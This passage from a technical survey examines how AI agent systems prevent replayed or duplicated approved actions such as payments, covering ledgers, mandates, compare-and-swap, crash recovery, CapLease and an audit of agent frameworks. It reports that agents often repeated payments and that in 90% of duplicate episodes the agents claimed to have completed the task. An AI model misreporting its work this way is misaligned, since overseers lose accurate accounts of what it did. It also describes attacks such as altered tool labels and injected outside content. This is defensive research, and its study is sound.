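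Advisories establish that a fault existed in certain versions, but they don't show how often anyone exploited it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency adds an assessment to many CVE records, and its entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) lists exploitation as "none" on 9 March, four days after publication. The agency entered the same value for CVE-2026-32978 on 30 March, one day after publication. Assessments made so early can't rule out later attacks on installations that hadn't been upgraded, or earlier attacks that nobody had noticed.

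## Reuse of a spent token: payment ledgers and a tool broker

OpenClaw's repairs tie an approval to the machine, settings and file that the operator approved, but a request that matches all three can still arrive twice. The executor can't detect the repeat from the tag or the expiry time, so it relies on its record of redeemed tokens. How well this works depends on how the executor updates the record when requests arrive at the same time, and on how much of the record survives a crash.

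### A ledger that marks payments as consumed

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that lets an agent pay for individual requests to a web service. It builds on HTTP 402, the web's status code for "payment required", and imitates UPI, India's real-time bank transfer system. The agent asks for data, and the server replies with a reference number and a price. The agent pays, receives a token and repeats its request with the token attached. The token contains the reference number, the amount and an expiry time 300 seconds ahead, with an HMAC-SHA256 tag over all three.

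The server keeps a ledger in SQLite, a small database stored in a single file. Each reference number has one row, which moves through four states:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| CHALLENGED | The server has asked for payment |
| INITIATED | Settlement has begun |
| SETTLED | The payment has gone through, and the row holds the token |
| CONSUMED | The agent has exchanged the token for the data |

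The server releases the data only if the tag is correct, the token hasn't expired and the row is marked SETTLED. It then marks the row CONSUMED, and no later step changes it back, so the server refuses any copy of the token presented after that.

The APEX ledger is stricter than a list of used tokens. With a list, a missing identifier counts as unused, so losing the list makes every unexpired token usable again. APEX requires a row marked SETTLED, so if somebody deletes the ledger, the server refuses every token, including those customers have paid for but not used.

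Legitimate retries after a timeout need separate handling. The agent chooses an idempotency key, which identifies the payment, and sends the same key with every retry. If the server receives that key again, it returns the token it already issued and doesn't settle the payment a second time. This creates a second copy of the token, but both copies point to the same row, so only one can buy the data. If a request gives a different key for a payment that has already settled, the server refuses it.

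Uddin and colleagues describe this rule for the payment step only. If the server marks the row CONSUMED and the connection then drops, the agent has paid, has no data and holds a spent token. In this case, a single-use design protects the seller at the buyer's expense, unless it can handle uncertain outcomes.

In the experiments, the server refused all 20 replayed tokens, both with and without a spending policy. It also refused all 20 invalid tokens and returned the original token in all 10 payment-retry trials. A third mode charged nothing and checked no tokens, so its results don't isolate the effect of the ledger. A useful comparison would have been a server that checked the tag and expiry time but ignored the CONSUMED state.

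The replay trials presented each token again only after its first use had finished, so they didn't test two simultaneous requests. In the expiry trials, the program waited two seconds before using tokens that lasted 300 seconds, so the server correctly accepted all 10 and expiry wasn't tested. Uddin and colleagues also simulated the payments and ran everything on one machine with one database. They plan to move the ledger to a replicated database, which stores copies on several machines. A server that reads an outdated copy could then find a consumed row still marked SETTLED.

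### Single use in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent pay a merchant while its user is elsewhere. The user authorises the purchase in advance through mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may do. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. An intent mandate records what the user asked for, a cart mandate records the goods the merchant offered and the user approved, and a payment mandate passes the authorisation to the companies that handle the payment.

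A mandate carries a signature and an expiry time. According to Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, the AP2 specification doesn't require the verifier to refuse a second use before the mandate expires. They argue that agents make this omission more serious. In an ordinary web shop, a person presses the payment button within a session that the shop can follow. Agent software retries automatically when a reply is late. It also runs tasks in parallel and delegates them to other agents, so two workers may hold the same mandate and both try to complete the purchase. Developers may also replay recorded runs to find a bug. A mandate can be reused in all these ways without an attacker, but an attacker who can read the system's logs could also copy a mandate from them.

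Lan and colleagues put a verifier in front of the merchant. The verifier checks the signature and the mandate's age, then compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope with the one the user signed. Finally, it tries to add the mandate's nonce to a registry, using an operation that succeeds only if the nonce isn't already there. If any check fails, the verifier refuses the request before it reaches the merchant.

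Unlike APEX, the study compares its full verifier with a baseline that checks only the signature and expiry time. The baseline stopped none of the simulated attacks, and the full verifier stopped all of them. The baseline follows the specification literally, but real AP2 services may add their own checks, so the result doesn't measure how they behave. The baseline's failure was also almost inevitable, because a program that never records nonces can't recognise a reused one.

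A version of the verifier with only the nonce registry stopped repeated use for the same purchase but let through mandates redirected to a different merchant or task. A version with only the context hash stopped the redirected mandates but allowed repeated use for the same purchase. The registry probably missed redirected mandates because it doesn't check which merchant or task a mandate is for, and a redirected mandate can arrive before the genuine request, when its nonce is still unused.

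The reported overhead is small, about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests per second. Lan and colleagues attribute about 1.0 millisecond of this to the registry, 2.5 to the signature and 0.2 to the context hash. At the lowest load the three figures are exactly 1.000, 2.500 and 0.200, which suggests they may be settings of the simulation. The figures are weak evidence of how much time a registry would add in production.

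### Two requests at once

Suppose two copies of the accountant's $500 token reach the executor within a few milliseconds of each other. The executor runs several requests in parallel, and its code reads the redemption record and then writes to it in a separate step.

| Time | Request A | Request B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads the record and finds the token unused | | Unused |
| 1 ms | | Reads the record and finds the token unused | Unused |
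| 2 ms | Marks the token as used | | Used |
| 3 ms | | Marks the token as used | Used |
| 4 ms | Pays $500 | Pays $500 | Used |

The final record is correct, and the executor marked the token before paying, but the firm has paid $1,000. Request B acted on information that was out of date by the time it wrote. Testing may miss the fault because it appears only when the second read falls between the first read and the first write.

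A compare-and-swap closes this gap. It is one indivisible step that changes a stored value only if the value is still the expected one, and that reports whether it made the change. Both requests now ask the store to change the token from unused to used:

| Time | Request A | Request B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Asks for the change, which succeeds | | Used |
| 1 ms | | Asks for the change, which fails | Used |
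| 2 ms | Pays $500 | Refuses the call | Used |

The store has to carry out the two steps one after the other, even if the requests arrive at the same instant. The first marks the token as used, so the second fails. If a thousand copies arrive, 999 fail. In a database, the programmer can write the step as a single update that applies only to a row with this identifier and the state "unused". The code must then check that exactly one row changed, because an update that changes no rows doesn't normally count as an error.

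Lan and colleagues use an operation that stores a nonce only if it is absent, which serves the same purpose for a list of used tokens. In APEX, each transaction instead takes the database's write lock before it reads the row, so a second request has to wait and then finds the row marked CONSUMED. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* handles one request at a time, which prevents this race but makes every agent wait while another agent's program runs.

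All of these methods need a single authoritative record. If two executors keep separate lists, each can run compare-and-swap correctly and still accept a copy of the same token. Lan and colleagues therefore state that their perfect results depend on a strongly consistent store, where once a write succeeds, every later read on any machine reflects it. Many replicated databases relax this rule for speed.

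*PACE* puts the compare-and-swap in the executor and ties the token to the state of the task. The token's tag covers the attempt's identifier, a sequence number, a hash of the proposed call, a hash of any restrictions on the call, and two version numbers. The execution version changes whenever the task's recorded data or their labels change, and the policy epoch changes whenever an operator alters the rules or permissions. The executor compares both versions with their current values before it spends the token.

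If the accountant approves the $500 payment and the agent then fetches new bank details for the supplier, the execution version changes, and the executor refuses the token because the approval predates the new details. *PACE* requires this refusal and forbids the executor from silently updating the request and continuing. The version also changes when the system records the outcome of a finished payment. This adds a second defence against replay, because a copy of the token is then out of date as well as spent.

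Harmless changes also invalidate tokens, so an agent that reads an unrelated file between approval and payment may have to ask for approval again. *PACE* also reserves only one call at a time, which fits poorly with agents that work in parallel. The paper specifies this protocol for distributed deployments but leaves it out of the prototype it evaluates, so the benchmark results don't measure how well it works.

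### Recording and paying in one transaction

Even with a compare-and-swap, the executor updates its record and the bank moves the money in two separate steps. On a blockchain, one program can do both. EIP-3009, which You et al. describe, is a standard for payment authorisations that the dollar-backed cryptocurrency USDC supports. The payer signs the sender, recipient, amount, validity period and a 32-byte nonce. The USDC contract, the program on the blockchain that holds the balances, checks that the payer hasn't used the nonce before. It then marks the nonce as used and transfers the money in the same transaction, so either both changes take effect or neither does. The blockchain also puts transactions in order, so if two of them use the same authorisation, only one can succeed.

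You et al. ran the deployed contract code on a local copy of the blockchain and tried to draw a second payment on each of 300 authorisations. The contract rejected every attempt. The accountant's firm can't copy this arrangement, because its executor can't include the bank's ledger in its own database transaction. If the executor crashes after marking the token as spent but before the bank replies, its records show that the token is spent but not whether the supplier has the money.

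### What a restart erases

Suppose the executor keeps its list of used tokens in memory. The agent redeems the $500 token at 12:00:05, and the token expires at 12:01:00. At 12:00:20 the executor restarts, perhaps because of a routine update, and the list is erased. When a copy of the token arrives at 12:00:30, the executor pays again. An attacker who can crash the executor can cause this without waiting for an update.

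A power cut can erase a new entry even after the program has saved the list to a file, because an operating system usually holds new data in memory for a while before writing it to the disk. The program has to make the operating system finish the write, and wait for confirmation, before it accepts the token.

The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* stands between coding agents and the files, programs and network connections they use. Each agent signs its requests with its own key and gives each one a timestamp and a 128-bit random number, or nonce. Even among a billion requests, the chance of two nonces matching by accident is below 1 in 10²⁰. The broker records nonces and request identifiers in a replay log and refuses a repeat of either within its 30-second window.

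The broker also rejects any request with a timestamp earlier than the broker's most recent start. This rule alone would stop nearly every replay after a restart, because the captured request must have been sent before the restart. However, the broker accepts timestamps up to one second ahead of its clock. If it accepted a request dated 0.8 seconds ahead and restarted before that time arrived, the request's timestamp would be later than the new start time, and the broker would need the log on disk to catch a replay.

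The startup rule suits requests that an agent can easily sign again. It would be less convenient for the accountant's tokens, because each restart would cancel her unused approvals and she would have to give them again. An executor with a reliable log can still accept unused tokens after a restart.

*Names Are Not Objects* lists replay across a restart among the gaps its author found in the system and closed. The test captures a signed request, waits for the broker to restart and sends the request again. The finished broker rejects it. With the freshness checks removed, this attack succeeds, and so does a replay without a restart.

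Most of the broker's delay comes from waiting for the disk. A request that does no work takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds, about 3.6 of which are spent on authentication, including the write to the replay log. One client can complete about 200 small file reads per second, and with up to 16 clients the total rises only to about 300. That is more than enough for a firm's invoices but far below the 10,000 requests per second in the AP2 simulation. Lan and colleagues describe their registry as ephemeral, and none of their three attack scenarios involves a restart, so their lower delay doesn't include the time needed to preserve the registry through one.

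*PACE* applies the same order to the call itself. The executor must commit a record of the dispatch to disk before it sends anything outside. If no record exists after a crash, the executor never sent the call, and the system can safely cancel it. If the record exists but no result does, the call may or may not have taken effect. *PACE* therefore guarantees that a token works only once, but not that the call is delivered exactly once.

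A nonce on each request stops somebody from reusing a captured message, but the agent holds its own signing key and can create new messages. When the broker's policy requires a person's consent, the approval is therefore a separate record that expires after ten minutes, and the broker marks it as consumed on first use. If an agent signs a new request that cites a consumed approval, the request passes the nonce check but fails the approval check.

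The approval record also has a race condition. The broker might mark an approval as consumed after the reviewer's program has read the list of approvals. If the program then adds a new decision to its older copy and saves it, the consumed approval becomes usable again. To prevent this, the broker and the reviewer's program share a file lock, which each holds from the moment it reads the list until it has finished writing.

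### How long to keep a record

The executor has to keep an entry slightly longer than the token's stated lifetime, because computers' clocks disagree and many verifiers therefore accept tokens for a few seconds after expiry. Let e be the expiry time in the token, τ the extra time that executors allow, and δ the largest error in any machine's clock. An executor with a slow clock may accept the token until the true time e + τ + δ. A fast database clock may then read e + τ + 2δ, so the database must keep the entry until its clock has passed that time. If the $500 token expires at 12:01:00, the executors allow 5 extra seconds and every clock is accurate to within 2 seconds, the database must keep the entry until its clock has passed 12:01:09.

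Lan and colleagues' published algorithm can accept a replayed mandate if the issuing machine's clock runs slightly fast. The algorithm refuses a mandate whose timestamp is more than 60 seconds old, and it deletes the nonce 60 seconds after first use. If the clock is 5 seconds fast and the agent uses the mandate immediately, the verifier deletes the nonce after 60 seconds but accepts the timestamp for 65, so a copy that arrives in the last 5 seconds passes every check.

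Leong's file-deletion prototype had a similar fault with records dated in the future. Lan and colleagues discuss clock differences mainly as a reason a verifier might refuse honest mandates, and suggest a tolerance of 5 seconds. The fix is to refuse timestamps further ahead than the tolerance, and to calculate the deletion time from the mandate's expiry time rather than the time of use.

The storage needed is proportional to the number of tokens redeemed per second and to how long the executor keeps each entry. Lan and colleagues tested windows of up to 300 seconds at 10,000 requests per second and found that storage levelled off at about 12 megabytes, which they interpret as a limit set by peak concurrency. But the test lasted only 10 seconds, so it could create at most 100,000 entries, at roughly 120 bytes each. In a longer test at the same rate, a 60-second window would hold 600,000 entries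 in about 72 megabytes, and a 300-second window would need about 360 megabytes. A modern server can easily store either amount, so saving storage is a poor reason to delete entries early.

### Restoring an old copy

A record of spent tokens that survives a restart can still lose entries when it is restored from a backup. Suppose the executor's disk fails at 12:00:20 and an administrator restores the previous night's backup. The backup has no entry for the token that the agent redeemed at 12:00:05, so the token is usable again until it expires. Any other backup from before 12:00:05 would have the same effect. APEX's ledger is exposed for a shorter time, because a spent token becomes usable again only if the backup dates from between payment and use, when the row's status was SETTLED.

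The same fault can occur without restoring a backup. An administrator may return a virtual machine to an earlier snapshot, or the main database may fail before sending its latest entries to the copy that takes over. An attacker with access to the storage could also replace the current file with an older one.

A tag or checksum on the database doesn't reveal the change, because the old copy was genuine when the executor made it. The audit log in *Names Are Not Objects* has the same problem. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so someone who removes the latest entries leaves a shorter log that is still consistent. An auditor can detect the removal only by comparing the log with a later hash or receipt kept elsewhere.

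Designs for single-use tokens often assume that this risk is already handled. *PACE* lists rollback protection among the conditions that its stores must meet, and Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't return the record to an earlier state. *PACE*'s version numbers also depend on this assumption. If a rollback restores both the execution version and the list of spent tokens to their earlier state, an old token matches the current state again. A deployment would have to keep the version, or a counter that only increases, where restoring a backup won't overwrite it.

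Cryptography can't ensure that a token is used only once. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes signed mission tokens for robots that a language model controls. Each token states which robot may act, on which objects, in which areas and until when. A gate checks every action, along with the token's nonce and expiry time, and the paper claims a proof that the gate resists replay. Chepuri and Srivastava distinguish guarantees that follow from the signature scheme from those that depend on sound engineering. The gate's record of used nonces depends on engineering, because if somebody restores the gate's storage to an earlier state, the record of a token's use can be lost while its signature remains valid. A hospital robot might then deliver the same medicine twice on one authorisation. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that arose in 240 live attack trials, but those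 trials tested attempts to change the mission, not the loss of stored nonces.

Short lifetimes make recovery from a restored backup fairly simple. The executor can refuse every token until the longest possible lifetime has passed, plus an allowance for clock error. By then, no old token can still be valid. In the payment example, this means about a minute without payments. Alternatively, the executor can refuse only tokens issued before the restoration, much as the broker refuses requests signed before it started, and let the agent ask for new ones. The issuer then needs accurate records of which approvals have already led to a payment, and those records may also be wrong if they came from the same backup.

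## New tokens for an approval already used: CapLease

Even if the executor records every redeemed token, it can pay twice if the issuer makes a second token for the same approval. Suppose the agent redeems the accountant's token and the bank sends the supplier $500, but the bank's acknowledgement never arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it asks again. The router finds the accountant's approval on file, and the issuer creates another token with a new identifier. This token has a correct tag, a matching digest and no entry in the redemption record, so the executor accepts it and the bank sends the supplier another $500.

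Xu and colleagues call this failure semantic replay. It occurs when a system issues, admits or carries out an approved action more times than the approval allows, even if the executor accepts each token only once. Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval, and every token for that approval refers to the same record.

### How often agents ask again

To measure how often agents repeat a request, Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions. They tested each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds, for 10,152 runs. In 4,036 runs (39.8%), the agent proposed a second call with the same effect as the first.

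| What followed the first call | Runs with an equivalent second request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation to another agent, or a restart | 24.0% |

Every run included an uncertain outcome, so 39.8% isn't the rate in ordinary use. All four rates also end in .0 when given to one decimal place. Rounding doesn't seem to explain this, because their average gives almost exactly the overall count. With measured rates, this would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times, so the row-level data in the paper's supplement is worth checking before relying on these rates.

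An agent may be right to request a payment again, since the first one may have failed. A careful agent can look up the result before it tries again, and recent models often do. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services that could lose, delay or duplicate requests. When an action had taken effect but the call timed out, the six frontier models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes. But when the original request was still in transit, the lookup found nothing, and the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of any model, at 25%.

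Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless there is a limit on how long a request may stay in transit. The agent sees a timeout and then an empty list of payments whether the bank never received the $500 request or the request is waiting in a queue and will take effect later. It therefore has to behave the same way in both cases. If it would pay again within time T when the first request was lost, it also pays again within T when the request is only delayed. If a completed payment takes time λ to appear in the list, any delay longer than T + λ then produces two payments.

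Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the correct result in 99% of episodes. Li then used delays between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting an hour gave the correct result in only 84% of episodes, which lasted 50 simulated minutes on average.

### What counts as one approval

CapLease identifies an approval by the action σ, the confirmation event e and the permitted number of uses b:

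α = (σ, e, b)

The action consists of the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. The confirmation event is the accountant's decision to approve, which has its own identifier. For the $500 payment, b is 1. α doesn't include the token's identifier, so the approval stays the same however many tokens the issuer makes for it.

The confirmation event distinguishes a retry from a new payment. If the firm owes the same supplier another $500 next month, the action is identical, but the accountant confirms it again, which creates a new approval. A ledger that recorded only actions would reject next month's payment as a duplicate.

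CapLease excludes the executor, session, task and version numbers from α, so changing one of them doesn't create another approval. An agent that restarts in a new session therefore can't use the same approval to make another payment.

The confirmation's identifier must also stay the same across retries. If the accountant's connection drops and her browser resends the decision under a new identifier, the ledger records two decisions. Xu and colleagues require the confirmation service to return the same identifier for every retry of the same prompt. If it doesn't, they treat that as a fault in a trusted component, which CapLease can't correct.

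The protocol aims to keep three counts within the permitted number of uses:

- N_issue(α) ≤ b, where N_issue is the number of uses the issuer makes available.
- N_admit(α) ≤ b, where N_admit is the number of uses the executor admits for execution.
- N_effect(α) ≤ b, where N_effect is the number of times the action takes effect, such as payments the bank makes.

Each bound can fail even when the earlier ones hold. For example, two executors might both start the one use that the issuer made available, or one executor might start it once but send the bank two requests.

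### Issued, Prepared and Committed

The ledger is an SQL database with a slot for each permitted use. A slot moves through the states Issued, Prepared and Committed as follows:

1. The issuer works out σ from the complete call and the tool's trusted description, and checks that the confirmation covers this action and number of uses. It then looks for a record with the same σ and e. If it finds none, it creates one with its slots marked Issued. If it finds one, it returns that record and adds no new uses.
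2. The executor checks the token's tag, expiry time, action and versions, and confirms that it is the executor named in the token. It then uses a compare-and-swap to change the slot from Issued to Prepared. The ledger assigns the slot an idempotency key, which the bank can use to recognise a retry.
3. The executor sends the call to the bank with this key.
4. The bank returns a receipt containing the key. The ledger checks that the key matches and marks the slot Committed.

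The database enforces uniqueness over σ and e, so two simultaneous requests can't create two records for one approval. In the example, the agent's second request leads back to the original record, where the only slot is already Prepared, so the executor can finish that payment but can't start another.

The idempotency key is

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

where H is a hash function, ν is the record's identifier, j is the slot number and ‖ joins the values. If the accountant approves three identical payments, each slot has a different key, so the bank can tell them apart. Every retry of the second payment carries the second slot's key.

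The accountant can withdraw her approval while the slot is Issued. Once it is Prepared, the request may already have left, so the executor has to find out what happened to it. The same database puts both changes in order, so a withdrawal and a payment can't both succeed. An agent may pass the approval to another agent, but this uses or reserves part of the original allowance. The second agent can't change the action or the confirmation.

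Like *PACE*, CapLease records the attempt before it contacts the bank, so the executor can recover after a crash:

| State after the crash | What the executor knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | It never sent the call | Starts normally if the approval is still valid |
| Prepared | The bank may or may not have paid | Repeats the call with the same key |
| Committed | The bank confirmed the payment | Nothing |

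*AID-Guard* (2026) describes a similar recovery rule. After a crash, its software may only look up the final result or repeat the exact request under the same identity. It never treats a missing response as evidence that nothing happened.

### When the bank ignores the key

The bound on effects depends on whether the bank honours the key. Suppose the bank pays $500 and the executor crashes before it receives the receipt. After the restart, the executor finds the slot Prepared and repeats the call with the same key. If the bank honours the key, it finds the earlier payment and returns its result. Otherwise it pays another $500, and the supplier has received two payments although the ledger has issued and admitted one use.

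With a bank that honours the key, the counts satisfy

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

If the bank doesn't support keys, the first inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues tested a service that ignored keys and got duplicate effects. The comparison table in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) lists an idempotent receiver as the condition for CapLease's recovery. Without key support, the executor can refuse to retry, but the supplier may then go unpaid until somebody asks the bank what happened.

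Even when a service supports keys, *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry after a timeout as protected only if it uses the original key, the operation and its contents haven't changed, and the service still stores the key. The service in the paper's simulation guarantees to keep keys for 24 hours. If a bank did the same, an executor that crashed on Friday and resumed on Monday could pay twice even with the correct key. The executor should stop retrying automatically before the key expires and have somebody check the payment.

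Liu and colleagues allow a retry without a valid key only if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt has ended, had no effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result isn't enough, because the attempt may still be running or its result may not be visible yet.

Li changed the sandbox so that every action that needed a key accepted one. The share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%, although nobody told the agents to use the keys. In the episodes with delayed requests, agents retried with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, 68% caused a duplicate. The other duplicates came from two retries where the agent made up a new key. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so agents' reports are an unreliable way to detect double payments.

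### Who chooses the key

In CapLease the ledger derives the key, so the agent cannot change it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the agent chooses the key. The agent transfers $500 with a reference number it has just generated. The payee's confirmation service then returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent, and the agent's software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. With no memory of the payment, the agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank treats it as a new payment. The duplicate payment occurred in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. The experiment was small, with one model and a simulated bank, but the cause is clear from the sequence of events.

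Models can also pick the wrong key even when they have the valid one. Liu and colleagues gave models a valid key and an invalid one and asked what to do after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other models from the same series, Sol and Terra, used the valid key every time. The study covers only four software tasks and a few wordings, so we can't tell from it how common the mistake is.

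Ordinary software can also derive a poor key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's contents and a time interval. If a retry falls into the next interval, or another agent takes over the task, the key changes and the bank may pay twice. If the firm deliberately makes two identical payments within one interval, they share a key and the bank ignores the second. CapLease avoids both problems because its key comes from the approval's record and slot number.

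The designer has to keep that record outside the agent's checkpoints, or restoring the agent would also return the slot to Issued.

### CapLease, SUDP and other controls

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with several published systems on 282 workflows. Each workflow included an unauthorised first action, a change to the arguments, a request for a new token after the approval had been used, and a second use of the same token. Three of the systems mainly decide whether to allow an action. Progent applies privilege policies, PACT checks each argument's source and authority, and AIRGuard checks authority just before execution.

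The fourth system is the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, designed so that an agent can cause an action that needs a password or API key without holding the secret. A component called the custodian keeps the secret and makes the call. It first generates a random value r for the proposed operation o. The user reviews the operation, and her device signs

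β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where the label marks the purpose of the signature. The custodian checks the signed grant and deletes r at the first attempt to redeem it, even if the attempt fails. The operation includes an expiry time and a permitted number of uses, which can be one for a payment or unlimited for a low-risk task such as reading an inbox.

The table gives the share of workflows in which each failure occurred.

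| System | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease without an authority check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

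CapLease needs a separate authority check because its ledger counts uses but doesn't assess whether the action was a good idea. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard don't claim to count uses, so their scores of 100% reflect a problem they weren't designed to solve.

SUDP's result is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report that SUDP stopped reuse of the same grant but allowed a fresh grant under the same confirmation. In the protocol Yu and colleagues describe, each new grant needs a new signature from the user's device over a new random value, so a second grant without a second decision is possible only if software signs on the user's behalf. Yu and colleagues do allow the authoriser to be an agent. If the authoriser is human, the accountant would see a second request for $500, and the 100% depends on how Xu and colleagues modelled her confirmation.

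She might well approve the second request because she thinks the first payment failed. SUDP would treat this as a new authorisation, and so would CapLease, because a new confirmation creates a new record. CapLease prevents the double payment only if the router finds the unfinished record before it prompts her again. If the router has to prompt her, it should warn her that an earlier payment to the same supplier may already have gone through.

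### Tests under load and after crashes

Xu and colleagues also ran 7,896 tests with approvals for one, two, five or ten uses, and none of the three counts exceeded its bound. CapLease allowed every approved use in all 1,128 legitimate combinations of action and use limit, so its safety didn't come from refusing everything. There were also no failures in tests where eight workers tried to use the same approval at once, or in tests where withdrawals raced against payments.

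CapLease's crash-recovery tests killed and restarted the process in 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. With a service that honoured the key, no spent approval became usable again and no action took effect twice. The tests cover program crashes but not power cuts, because killing a process leaves the operating system running to finish its writes.

Issuing, preparing and committing took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of runs finished within 1.41 milliseconds. With eight workers, the ledger handled 4,650 operations per second. The delay is small compared with the time a bank transfer takes, but sharing the ledger between several machines would add network time.

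Refusing a call can leave a task unfinished if the agent doesn't know what to do next. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely finished 9 when CapLease refused a call without a structured explanation, 37 when it returned structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason to make a new plan. An explanation such as "this payment is already in progress" gives the agent a reason to wait instead of rewording the request.

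### Recognising the same action

The uniqueness rule works only if two requests for the same payment produce the same σ. Xu and colleagues call it evasion when equivalent calls get different identities, and a collision when different calls get the same one. They tested the rules on 648 pairs of calls to 27 high-risk tools. In half the pairs, the two calls had the same effect, and in the other half they had different effects. The developers hadn't used any of these pairs to write the rules.

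Rules written for each tool reduced evasion from 45 to 3 of the 324 equivalent pairs (13.9% to 0.9%). The test found no collisions among the 324 pairs with different effects. If the pairs were independent, this would put the true collision rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. Many of the pairs involve the same tool, so the real uncertainty is greater. A new tool would need its own rules, and the test doesn't show how well somebody else would write them.

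If a match is missed, the issuer should refuse the call, because it checks that the confirmation covers the action and the call appears to be a different one. The router may then ask the accountant to approve what looks like a new payment, and if she agrees, the supplier gets paid twice. A collision could be more serious, because her approval of one action might cover another that she never saw.

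Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model for this comparison. After a restart, the model would compare the new call with a log. It would ignore differences in fields such as request numbers but treat a different amount or recipient as a new action. Nobody would have to write rules for each tool, but the model could misjudge a call or an attacker could mislead it. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but did not build this defence, so its error rate is unknown.

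### The same protection from a server-side ledger

Xu and colleagues built a second system, Server Ledger, to test whether CapLease's token contributes to the protection. Both systems use the same records and the same three states, but CapLease's token carries an authenticated copy of the approval's details, while Server Ledger keeps the details on the server and gives the executor only an authenticated reference. The two systems performed equally well in every replay and recovery test, so the protection comes from the stored state and the rules for changing it. Requests to OpenClaw's repaired gateway likewise refer to an approval that the gateway has stored.

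CapLease's token is useful when different components propose, authorise and execute an action, because each can read what the accountant approved. But the executor still has to contact the ledger before it acts. In an individual proposal for an internet standard, Schrock similarly treats a signed receipt and shared, durable state as inseparable parts of an approval that allows several purchases up to a spending limit.

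Both systems are equally exposed if an administrator restores an old copy of the ledger.

### Tools with the wrong label

CapLease relies on a description of each tool that states whether it has side effects, meaning that it changes something outside the agent. The authority check uses this description to decide which calls need authorisation. Xu and colleagues introduced one kind of error at a time into 9,584 security cases and counted how many led to an unsafe action:

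| Error in the trusted information | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A tool with side effects labelled as read-only | 9,302 (97.1%) |
| Outside content treated as the user's own instruction | 9,020 (94.1%) |
| The organisation's policy left out | 141 (1.5%) |

These figures measure how much damage each error can do, not how often developers make it. The ledger can't compensate for the wrong label because the authority check treats the call as harmless and lets it through. If a developer labels the payment tool read-only, the agent may be able to pay the supplier without the accountant seeing a request.

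Signing the descriptions prevents anyone from changing them later. In a test with 27 high-risk tools from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, Xu and colleagues altered each label to make the tool look safer. The version with signed descriptions rejected all 27 altered labels, and the unsigned version accepted them all. A signature doesn't help if the developer chose the wrong label. When a developer is unsure, labelling the tool as having side effects is safer, because if that label is wrong, the accountant only gets an unnecessary request for approval.

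## Tool calls run without a check: an audit of agent frameworks

CapLease's authority check misses a payment tool that a developer has wrongly labelled read-only, but many agents have no authority check at all. The software library underneath them runs any well-formed call to a tool on the agent's list. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June 2026 audit of three such libraries. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are general frameworks for building agents, while the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of the three checks whether the agent is allowed to make a particular call with particular values.

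### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

A framework gives the agent a list of tools, each with a schema that sets the type of every argument. A payment tool's schema might require an account number as text and an amount as a number. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating because it determines which tools the agent can use. Per-call authorisation determines whether a specific call may go ahead, given its payee and amount. A schema can't do that, because a $500 payment to the supplier and a $50,000 payment to a stranger both match it.

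A framework that accepts the model's values without checking them can become a confused deputy, a program that someone else leads into misusing its legitimate power. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system folder where it kept usage statistics, and Tymshare kept its billing records in the same folder. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

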